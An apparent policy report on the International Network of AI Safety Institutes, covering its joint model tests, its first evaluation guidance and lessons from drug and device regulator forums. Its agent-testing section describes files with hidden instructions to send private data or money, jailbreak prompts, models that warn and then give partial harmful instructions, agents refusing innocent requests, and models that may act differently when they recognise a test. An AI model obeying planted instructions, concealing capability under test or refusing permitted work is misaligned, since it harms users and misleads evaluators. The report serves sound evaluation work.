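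The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* attributes the problem to two differences in how the institutes ran the test, which they found by comparing their code and the model's answers. They had set different limits on how much the model could write and used different methods to extract its final answer. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

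A second benchmark checked whether the model would invent answers to questions that a text did not answer. Scores ranged from 73.3 in the UK to 82.7 in the US, with Singapore at 77.5. This time the institutes deliberately used different instructions. The US institute told the model to reason step by step and spent more time improving its prompt, while the other two used basic instructions. A nine-point gap could easily exceed the difference between two competing models, so a reader who saw only the scores might pick the wrong model.

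The members admitted that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish good models from one another. This mattered little for a trial of the method, and easy questions may even have helped, because a low score was more likely to result from a mistake by the testers.

Singapore led the second test, which covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Some were requests for help with crimes or with violating someone's privacy, and others were jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards.

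Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Of the five categories, protection was weakest against jailbreaks and strongest against intellectual property violations. In several languages, the models gave a warning but then supplied part of the harmful instructions.

The institutes also had another language model grade the answers, then had people check its grades. The model's grades were useful as a first pass but unreliable on subtle cases. Human graders had trouble too, and sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Most of the results come from a single run with few graders, so they can't support fine comparisons between languages. Vij and colleagues also don't say which of the two models did better, so the test can't be used to choose between them.

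### Testing agents

The third test was the largest and covered agents, which are models that can plan and use tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity.

In Singapore's part, the institutes gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to someone else. The tools were simulated, so the agents' actions had no real effects.

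UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports a pass rate of about 40% for agents in English. The highest rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. The highest rate in the earlier test of conversations was about 99%. UK AISI suggests that agents may be harder to make safe, but warns that the two tests used different models and topics.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) failed an agent if it did something harmful, but also if it refused an innocent request or, in one group of tasks, couldn't work the tools. A pass rate of 40% therefore doesn't mean that the agent did harm in the other 60% of cases. Some of those failures were overcaution or incompetence, which call for different remedies.

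The two automatic judges often disagreed with human graders, one in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages they were more lenient than the human graders, so an institute that relied on them alone would probably have judged the agents safer than they were.

For the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on a set of hacking problems, ten times per problem, and then varied the settings. Making the output more random lowered one model's accuracy and hardly affected the other's. Doubling the amount of text each agent could produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), hardly increased the number of successes. UK AISI warns that a stronger model might make better use of the higher limit.

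The testers also found bugs in their simulated computers. The agents had run into these bugs on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the bugs may have made the models look less capable than they were. Such an error is dangerous in a test of hacking ability because it could lead a government to underestimate a model's risk.

Korea and Singapore later ran a smaller joint test of whether agents could do customer service and office work without leaking data (Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). In its account of the July 2026 Seoul meeting, UK AISI did not mention a fourth exercise by the whole network.

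### The first shared guidance

The network's first guidance document took about seven months. Members held workshops with researchers and companies in San Diego in December 2025. In February they published eight points of agreement, including that testers should decide what they are testing for before they start, report how uncertain their results are, and give enough detail for others to repeat the work. They also listed five open questions, such as how much testers can reveal about dangerous capabilities without helping people misuse them. The UK then led the writing of the full document, which the network completed in time for the Seoul meeting in July.

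The network took seven months, compared with the ICH's five years for good clinical practice. Its members saved time by starting from an existing text, as the IMDRF did with its principles for machine learning. That text was NIST AI 800-2, a detailed American document, and the shared version repeatedly refers readers to it for more. NIST had put its draft out for public comment, but the network has not reported a consultation on the shared version.

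NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, meaning organizations that test models they did not build. It advises them to record every setting, keep complete logs, start with small runs to catch bugs, and check automatic judges against human ones. Much of its advice follows from the joint tests.

One recommendation is to keep the questions used for tuning the prompt separate from those used for the reported score, which addresses the problem that appeared when the Americans improved their prompt. An evaluator with 200 questions might use four to try out the model, 146 to find the instructions that work best, and the last 50 only once, for the score it reports. As with the test data for medical devices, using those 50 for tuning as well could make the score too high.

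Setting aside questions for tuning makes the final score less precise. With only 50 questions left, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about 14 percentage points either way. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that evaluators with many questions can use a smaller share for tuning.

Evaluators should also watch for cheating, such as a model looking up the answers online, and for signs that a model recognizes it is being tested. Test awareness is the harder problem, because a model may behave differently under test without mentioning the test. NAAIMES recommends reporting any awareness the model expresses and discussing how it might affect the results, but has no method for detecting awareness the model doesn't express.

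The document covers existing automated tests, mainly of what models can do. It does not cover attempts to break safeguards, how to build new tests, how likely a model is to misbehave, or whether a model would help a person carry out an attack. It also mostly excludes agents, although the network plans to address them next.

The most important omission from the first guidance is how to interpret results, which it explicitly excludes even though shared approaches to interpretation were among the network's aims in 2024. Two evaluators could follow every recommendation, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release. Drug regulators have this problem too, but each of them has to approve or reject the product. Most AI institutes never have to make that decision, so they are under less pressure to settle what a score means.

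NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for valid, reproducible evaluations. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, so companies in Europe have a legal reason to care about good testing methods, even though the network's guidance is not itself binding.

### What outsiders proposed in 2024

Kristina Fort's 2024 paper *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* argues that the institutes are well placed to work on standards, because they combine technical expertise with a government's authority to bring people together. Fort proposed three models:

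- The countries that signed the Seoul Declaration, a statement on AI from a summit in May 2024, would work together.
- The United States and other signatories would work with China.
- Countries from all over the world would take part.

She saw these as tracks that could run side by side, with the institutes keeping them consistent.

The network is closest to the first model, although it includes Kenya, which did not sign the declaration. So far, its main shared document is guidance for evaluators, not a formal standard. China is not a member, and the American aim of countering authoritarian influence makes the second model unlikely within the network, though it doesn't rule out separate talks. The third model has hardly begun, since no one has joined since the original ten members.

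Two think tanks also offered advice around the time of the launch. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) urged the members to settle their goals, how they would work together and their strategy toward other international bodies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy raised similar questions about what the network should work on first and how to organize its membership and coordination.

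The members have since made measurement their priority, at least for now. This focus has replaced broader plans for the network, including its early work on synthetic content, on which Australia and Canada led a research agenda in 2025. The UK coordinates the network, which partly settles the question of who leads it. The advice on membership still applies, because the network has published no conditions for joining.

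## Which features could transfer to AI safety institutes

The drug and device forums have had little influence on proposals for international AI bodies. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals and 59 existing institutions that could serve as models. The institutions range from nuclear inspectors to the climate panel but do not include the ICH, the GHTF or the IMDRF. The one most similar to these forums is probably the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes nonbinding food standards and rarely comes up in discussions of AI.

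Later papers also looked outside medicine for models. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) drew lessons from nanotechnology, environmental data, telecommunications and the web. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed a structure much like a regulator forum, with tiers of membership, working groups and a secretariat, but its examples were bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering.

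Others want something stronger than a voluntary forum. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) calls for a treaty under which a network of institutes could pause development of a dangerous model. The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to turn their institutes into regulators with enforcement powers.

None of these sources examines whether AI safety institutes could adopt the features of the drug and device forums. The comparisons below are inferences from the two forums' histories, and the workable versions are suggestions.

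### Diverging duties as a motive

Drug companies wanted harmonization because they were paying for overlapping studies. Frontier developers now face several sets of duties for the same models. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. New York will also require frameworks from 1 January 2027, but will give large developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the EU's code of practice, evaluations should be reproducible by others, and their results should hold outside the test.

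Governments also disagree about which models to cover. The EU's threshold for models with "systemic risk" is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations during training, according to Scholefield and colleagues. A US draft bill and a Chinese framework point to a threshold 10 to 100 times higher, roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*.

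So far, developers can handle most of these differences easily. A developer that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours can send much the same report to California 12 days early. It can also write one safety framework that satisfies the strictest state. Foreign drug companies once followed the FDA's rules for the same reason, without needing a forum.

The motive to harmonize will be stronger if governments start to require different tests. An auditor in Illinois and the EU's AI Office might ask for different evidence about the same danger in the same model. Repeating a test on a computer costs far less than repeating a two-year rat study, but losing a few weeks to duplicate testing before a release could matter more to a developer than the cost. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes teams testing models under intense time pressure to meet commercial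 schedules.

Officials at the network's first meeting were already worried that AI safety testing wasn't harmonized across countries, according to *Need for global AI safety-testing harmony voiced at initial meeting* (Swift, 2024). Faveri and colleagues, whose work Google's charitable arm funded, add that companies don't know which standards to follow or whom to hire to check that they comply.

But American developers can ask Congress to replace the state laws with one federal law, while drug companies had no legislature that could replace American, European and Japanese requirements with a single set. Diverging AI laws therefore give developers a weaker reason to support a forum than duplicate animal studies gave drug companies. That reason could become stronger if the EU and the United States begin to demand different tests.

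### Company experts without a vote

Drug regulators let company scientists help write guidelines because the companies knew things the agencies didn't. AI institutes also need developers' knowledge, but they have less power over the companies that have it. A few frontier developers know how the most capable models were built, and they usually decide who may test a model before its release. Most AI institutes can only ask for information and access, whereas a drug regulator can require a company's data before the company may sell a drug.

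This makes capture a serious risk. A developer that dislikes a draft guideline could give the institute less access to its next model. An institute that exists to test new models needs that access, so it might soften the draft before anyone complains. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that critics already worried that the institutes' close relationship with industry could affect their impartiality.

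Frontier developers are also less divided than the drug companies in the ICH. They compete fiercely, but they would probably all prefer lighter testing.

Institutes could write most of their guidance without the developers. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, is an example. None of its eight authors listed a frontier developer as an employer, but they consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and frontier developers.

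Institutes can also try a method on a model with public weights, as three of them did in the network's first joint test. Their capacity varies. In 2024, the UK institute had dozens of researchers and around £100 million, while the American one had about a dozen staff and $10 million, according to Araujo and colleagues.

A workable rule would be for institute staff to write the drafts. Developers could answer technical questions and send written comments, which the network would publish, but the institutes would decide without companies present. Adan and colleagues recommended a similar arrangement, with companies observing particular working groups. Everyone who helps with a draft should also declare who pays them.

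This wouldn't stop a developer from lobbying ministers or withholding a model. A legal right to test models, which the EU's AI Office has, solves the problem of withholding. The other institutes could at least publish a list of the developers that refused them access.

### Votes that members earn

The drug and device forums make newcomers adopt some guidance before they can vote on further guidance. This works because regulators want to join and the forums have plenty of guidance to adopt. The AI institutes' network has only one guidance document, so for now the same rule would require very little of newcomers.

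A requirement to implement shared guidance would be easy for AI safety institutes to meet. A drug regulator implements a guideline by applying it to other people's studies, which may require a change in national rules. An AI institute can implement guidance on testing by following it in its own tests, usually without needing anyone's permission.

Adan and colleagues would give votes to countries with established institutes and let countries with newer programs join working groups without voting. Under their plan, status depends on capacity and commitment, and full members need strong cybersecurity because they see everything the network shares. It would be better to apply the security requirement only to access to secrets, since weak cybersecurity is a poor reason to deny a country a vote on how to calculate a margin of error.

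The ICH's conditions are a better model than the IMDRF's because they are quicker to meet and easier to check. For example, an applicant to the institutes' network could qualify for a vote by attending two meetings, taking part in one joint test and publishing one evaluation that follows its guidance. A capable institute could do this in about a year. The ten current members should have to meet the same conditions, although the ICH's founders never had to meet theirs.

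A larger membership has drawbacks. Fort rated a global group high on legitimacy but low on expertise and speed, and a small group of like-minded countries the reverse. Tiered membership is one way to get some of the benefits of each. Poorer countries could also share a regional institute, since building one in every country would be wasteful.

China is the hardest case, because AI institutes handle more sensitive information than the device regulators China works with in the IMDRF. Adan and colleagues suggest admitting individual Chinese researchers or university centers as observers or associates. Fort thinks planning for AI incidents would be a good area for the United States and China to cooperate on. Either option is more realistic than giving the Chinese government a vote, because of the American position in the network.

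### Consensus, opt-outs and the speed of AI

The IMDRF's combination of consensus and opt-outs would suit the AI institutes. Their governments disagree about what the institutes are for, and NIST has said the American center will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests". With an opt-out, the center could decline a document without stopping the others from adopting it.

Frequent opt-outs by the United States would greatly weaken the shared guidance, because most of the leading frontier developers are American. A member that opts out should therefore have to publish its reasons, preferably tied to a specific part of the text. Others could then see whether it opted out because of a law, a security concern or a simple disagreement.

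Reaching consensus is also slow, while AI advances quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) released the reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the best models scored under 1%. By November, a model had reached 79% on the standard setup, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If a working group had started a guideline on using that test in March and taken the 18 months that the IMDRF considers quick, it would have finished in September 2027. If it had taken five years, as the ICH did for good clinical practice, it would have finished in 2031.

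Even the seven months the network spent on its first guidance is nearly as long as models took to go from failing the test to mostly passing it. Formal standards bodies would not solve this problem. Fort notes that the international committee on AI standards works slowly, and that such bodies typically revise a standard only every five years.

Evaluation methods stay useful longer than specific tests. NAAIMES advises evaluators to check whether a benchmark has become too easy to separate good models from one another. That advice was still useful in November, as it had been in March, because NAAIMES didn't tie it to a particular benchmark.

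The IMDRF's machine learning principles only partly support this reply. They hardly needed changing between 2021 and 2025, but one reason is that they left out generative AI.

The network could write a short core of general methods and put anything likely to become outdated into annexes. Each annex would expire after a year unless members renewed it. Some details may need updating sooner. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise computing thresholds as often as every couple of months. A body that works by consensus is unlikely to manage that, so an institute's staff would have to make such changes, and members could object afterward.

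### What evaluators can agree on

Speed would matter less if the science of AI evaluation were mature. Toxicologists had decades of experience with animal studies before the ICH met, and they could compare their predictions with what later happened to patients. AI evaluators have had a few years, and their test scores can still depend on how a prompt is worded. They also can't check a test for catastrophic risk by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's view that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe.

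An institute that endorsed a weak test would give it undeserved authority. Developers might then train their models to do well on it, and governments might stop looking for a better one.

The ICH's members agreed on nine-month animal studies while they still disagreed about what the results meant for patients, so toxicology was less settled than it looks. They only had to agree on what companies should do. AI institutes have already reached this kind of agreement on recording settings, repeating runs and checking automatic graders.

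The researcher Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarize, points out that low test scores are easier to interpret than high ones. A model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help someone make a biological weapon, but one that answers them well may still be little help to a novice, who also has to do the laboratory work.

The institutes could therefore begin by agreeing on what a low score rules out, provided the testers had tried hard to get the model's best performance. This agreement would be modest and would cover fewer models every year as scores rose. For high scores, Righetti suggests working backward from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a trial comparing novices who have a model's help with novices who don't.

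How much risk to accept is a political question, and Adan and colleagues sensibly want to keep it out of the network. Drug regulators also settle it outside the ICH, with each regulator deciding drug by drug in its own jurisdiction.

### Reports on who follows the guidance

The IMDRF's implementation grades and the ICH's surveys of drug companies both depend on members being willing to let others compare them.

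AI safety institutes could show more easily and convincingly than drug regulators that they follow shared guidance. An institute can link to a test report, and outsiders can check whether it gives the model's version, the number of runs and the margin of error. It is much harder for outsiders to find out how a drug agency's reviewers behave.

Researchers have already done something similar with AI developers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier developers' reports with the STREAM criteria. Those reports predate the standard, so the comparison provides a baseline rather than a measure of compliance.

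The ICH's method of asking companies would work less well, because there are so few frontier developers that an institute could probably guess who said what. A developer may also want to stay on good terms with the people who test its models, or to discredit them, so the network should ask independent evaluators and academics too.

Secret tests are a bigger problem, because if an institute publishes nothing, nobody else can check its claim to follow the guidance. The report should have a separate grade for this, such as "not shown", so that the institute doesn't get full credit. The American center, which has stopped publishing its research, might well receive that grade. It might also block the report, which is a reason for members to agree on the format before any of them gets a bad grade.

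### Guidance without a license

The most serious objection to copying the forums is that most AI institutes can't keep a model off the market. Unlike Japanese trial staff, who fear their inspectors, employees of a frontier developer have no reason to fear a visit from an institute that tests models only with the company's permission.

The forums' history also has no example of nonbinding guidance succeeding without at least one author who had power over the product. Developers may follow the network's advice when it is convenient or helps them find bugs, but they have less reason to follow it when a careful test would delay a release.

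An AI safety institute doesn't need regulatory power if another body has it. AI laws could refer to guidance from the network of institutes, as the EU's clinical trials law refers to the ICH's. The EU is the obvious place to start because its AI Office already supervises developers.

A requirement in one large market may be enough to change what companies do elsewhere, much as Canada's probably helps sustain the device regulators' single audit. A developer that prepares a careful test report for the EU could send it to the UK and Japan with little extra work. This depends on the EU asking for such reports and on developers wanting to sell there.

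American states could also use the network's guidance. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will need a standard for judging developers, and the state could tell them to consider the guidance. Illinois would then be adopting a text it did not help write, as the IMDRF's affiliates do.

Governments can also use procurement rules, which Faveri and colleagues list among the ways to influence companies without banning anything. A health ministry, for example, could refuse to buy a model that came without a proper test report. This would affect only developers that want government customers, but it would require no license.

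Some proposals would create the missing enforcement power. ControlAI wants institutes to enforce standards themselves. Maas and Villalobos describe a plan by Trager and others in which an international body would certify countries' oversight of AI, and countries that failed would face trade barriers. That comes close to recreating the control over market access that makes drug guidelines effective. But these plans need new laws, a treaty or both, which the founders of the drug and device forums avoided.

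There is also a case for keeping technical work separate from lawmaking. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* urges the UK to advance technical standards through the network and to pair any binding rules with incentives to comply. Under this division, institutes would work out how to test a model and leave legislators to decide who has to do it. An institute without enforcement powers may also find it easier to get voluntary cooperation. If developers stop cooperating, that advantage disappears and the case for ControlAI's plan becomes much stronger.

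### One test for several governments

The AI institutes' closest equivalent to the device regulators' single audit is their series of joint tests, but those were exercises in testing methods. A government that wanted to rely on another's result would have to know that both meant the same version of a model, with the same safeguards switched on.

It would also need to see enough of the result to trust it, but secrecy limits what developers and governments will share. Adan and colleagues write that a developer may refuse a voluntary test if it expects the institute to pass the results to nine other governments. They add that a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks may produce information that a government would share only with close intelligence partners, if at all. A good technique for bringing out a model's abilities could also help a rival build a stronger model.

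Institutes can often get around this by sharing only part of a result. Thurnherr's *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers each category of information separately. Testing software and definitions of an incident, for example, carry little risk. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026) suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as other institutes, and for the developer, which needs to know its model's weaknesses to fix them.

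McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer leave dangerous details out of its public report and show them to an independent body, which then adds a statement to the report. Cryptography and special hardware may also help. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) discusses using them to test a proprietary model while protecting both sides' secrets.

A government can use these methods to confirm that someone competent ran the test, but not to learn exactly what the model was able to do. That confirmation may be enough for a ministry choosing office software, but a ministry preparing for a new kind of cyberattack also needs to know exactly what the model can do.

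Relying on a single institute's test would also be premature. In the first joint test, the institutes found the problem with Singapore's math score only by comparing it with the others' results. For the most dangerous capabilities, at least two institutes should run each test, and the rest can rely on their combined result. When a new version of the model comes out, they should stop relying on that result until someone has checked the new version.

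Joint approval of auditors is the part of the audit program that would transfer best. Institutes could agree on what makes an independent evaluator competent, check each evaluator's work every year and publish a list of those they approve. Illinois could then accept an evaluator from the list for its audits, and the EU could give weight to the same evaluator's report. The institutes would share no secrets about any model, and each government would still reach its own conclusion.

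### A guideline from proposal to use

Suppose that Canada's institute proposes a common guideline on reporting tests for dangerous biological knowledge. It's a good first subject because the institutes could agree on what a report should contain without agreeing on how dangerous a model may be. They also have a text to start from, since STREAM lists 28 criteria for such reports. An imaginary timetable might look like this:

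| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Start | Canada's institute sends the other members a two-page proposal |
| Month 1 | Members agree on the scope and choose two institutes to lead |
| Months 2–3 | Institute staff write a draft, and developers answer technical questions |
| Month 4 | Anyone can comment for 30 days |
| Months 5–6 | The drafters revise the text and publish the comments with their replies |
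| Month 7 | The institutes adopt it without companies present, and any member that opts out gives its reasons |
| Month 8 | Canada, the UK and the EU begin to use it |
| Month 19 | The annex on current testing methods expires unless members renew it |

Seven months would match the network's pace on its first guidance. That may be optimistic, because this plan adds a public consultation.

Suppose a developer gives its new model 100 expert questions about dangerous viruses, and the model answers 87 correctly, up from 83 for the previous model. The developer might want to say that little has changed, while a critic might say that the new model is more dangerous. The two scores alone can't show who is right. The Canadian AI Safety Institute calculates that a score of 83 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 74% to 89%. The guideline would make the developer report this uncertainty.

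The developer would also have to state which version of the model it tested and whether the safeguards were on, because refusals may hide a capability until someone finds a way around them. It would report how human experts did on the same questions, how it graded the answers, and what score it had decided beforehand would rule out a concern. It would also disclose any disagreement among its staff about the result and how long they had to study it before the release.

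The questions themselves would stay secret. The developer would show them to the UK institute, which would add a short statement that it had examined them and found they matched the description. The public would see a harmless sample question.

Each of the three governments could then use the guideline in its own way:

- Canada publishes it as advice to evaluators, and its government departments ask for a report in this form when they buy an advanced model.
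- The UK institute follows it in its own tests and includes it in its voluntary agreements with developers.
- The EU's AI Office announces that it will treat a report in this form as good evidence under the code of practice. A developer may use another form but has to explain why it is as good.

The developer writes one report instead of three. Only the EU can penalize it for failing to show that it has met its duties, which is probably why it would write the report. A developer that ignored the guideline could still release its model in Canada and the UK.

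The guideline wouldn't improve the test itself. McCaslin and colleagues stress that their standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could report a poor test perfectly well. But an expert could tell from the report that the test was poor, which is often impossible now.

### The verdict on each feature

| Feature | What it depended on in the health forums | Do AI institutes have it? | Verdict |
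|---|---|---|---|
| Company experts advise but don't decide | Regulators with their own experts and a right to companies' data | Some have the experts, few have the right | Adopt now, with institute staff writing the drafts and all interests declared |
| Membership tiers tied to implementation | A body of guidance, and regulators that want to join | One document so far, and no published conditions for joining | Adopt once there is more guidance, with conditions an institute can meet in about a year |
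| Consensus with opt-outs | Members that mostly want the same text | Partly, though their governments' priorities differ | Adopt now, with published reasons for opting out and annexes that expire |
| Published implementation reports | Members willing to let others compare them | Yes for those that publish their tests | Adopt now, with outside checks and a separate grade for secret work |
| Adoption through national regulators | The power to keep a product off the market | Only the EU's AI Office has comparable powers | Works in the EU, and elsewhere only if laws or government buyers refer to the guidance |
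| One test or audit for several governments | Jointly supervised auditors and confidentiality agreements | Joint tests, but no shared approval of evaluators | Begin by approving evaluators together, and keep at least two institutes on the most dangerous tests |
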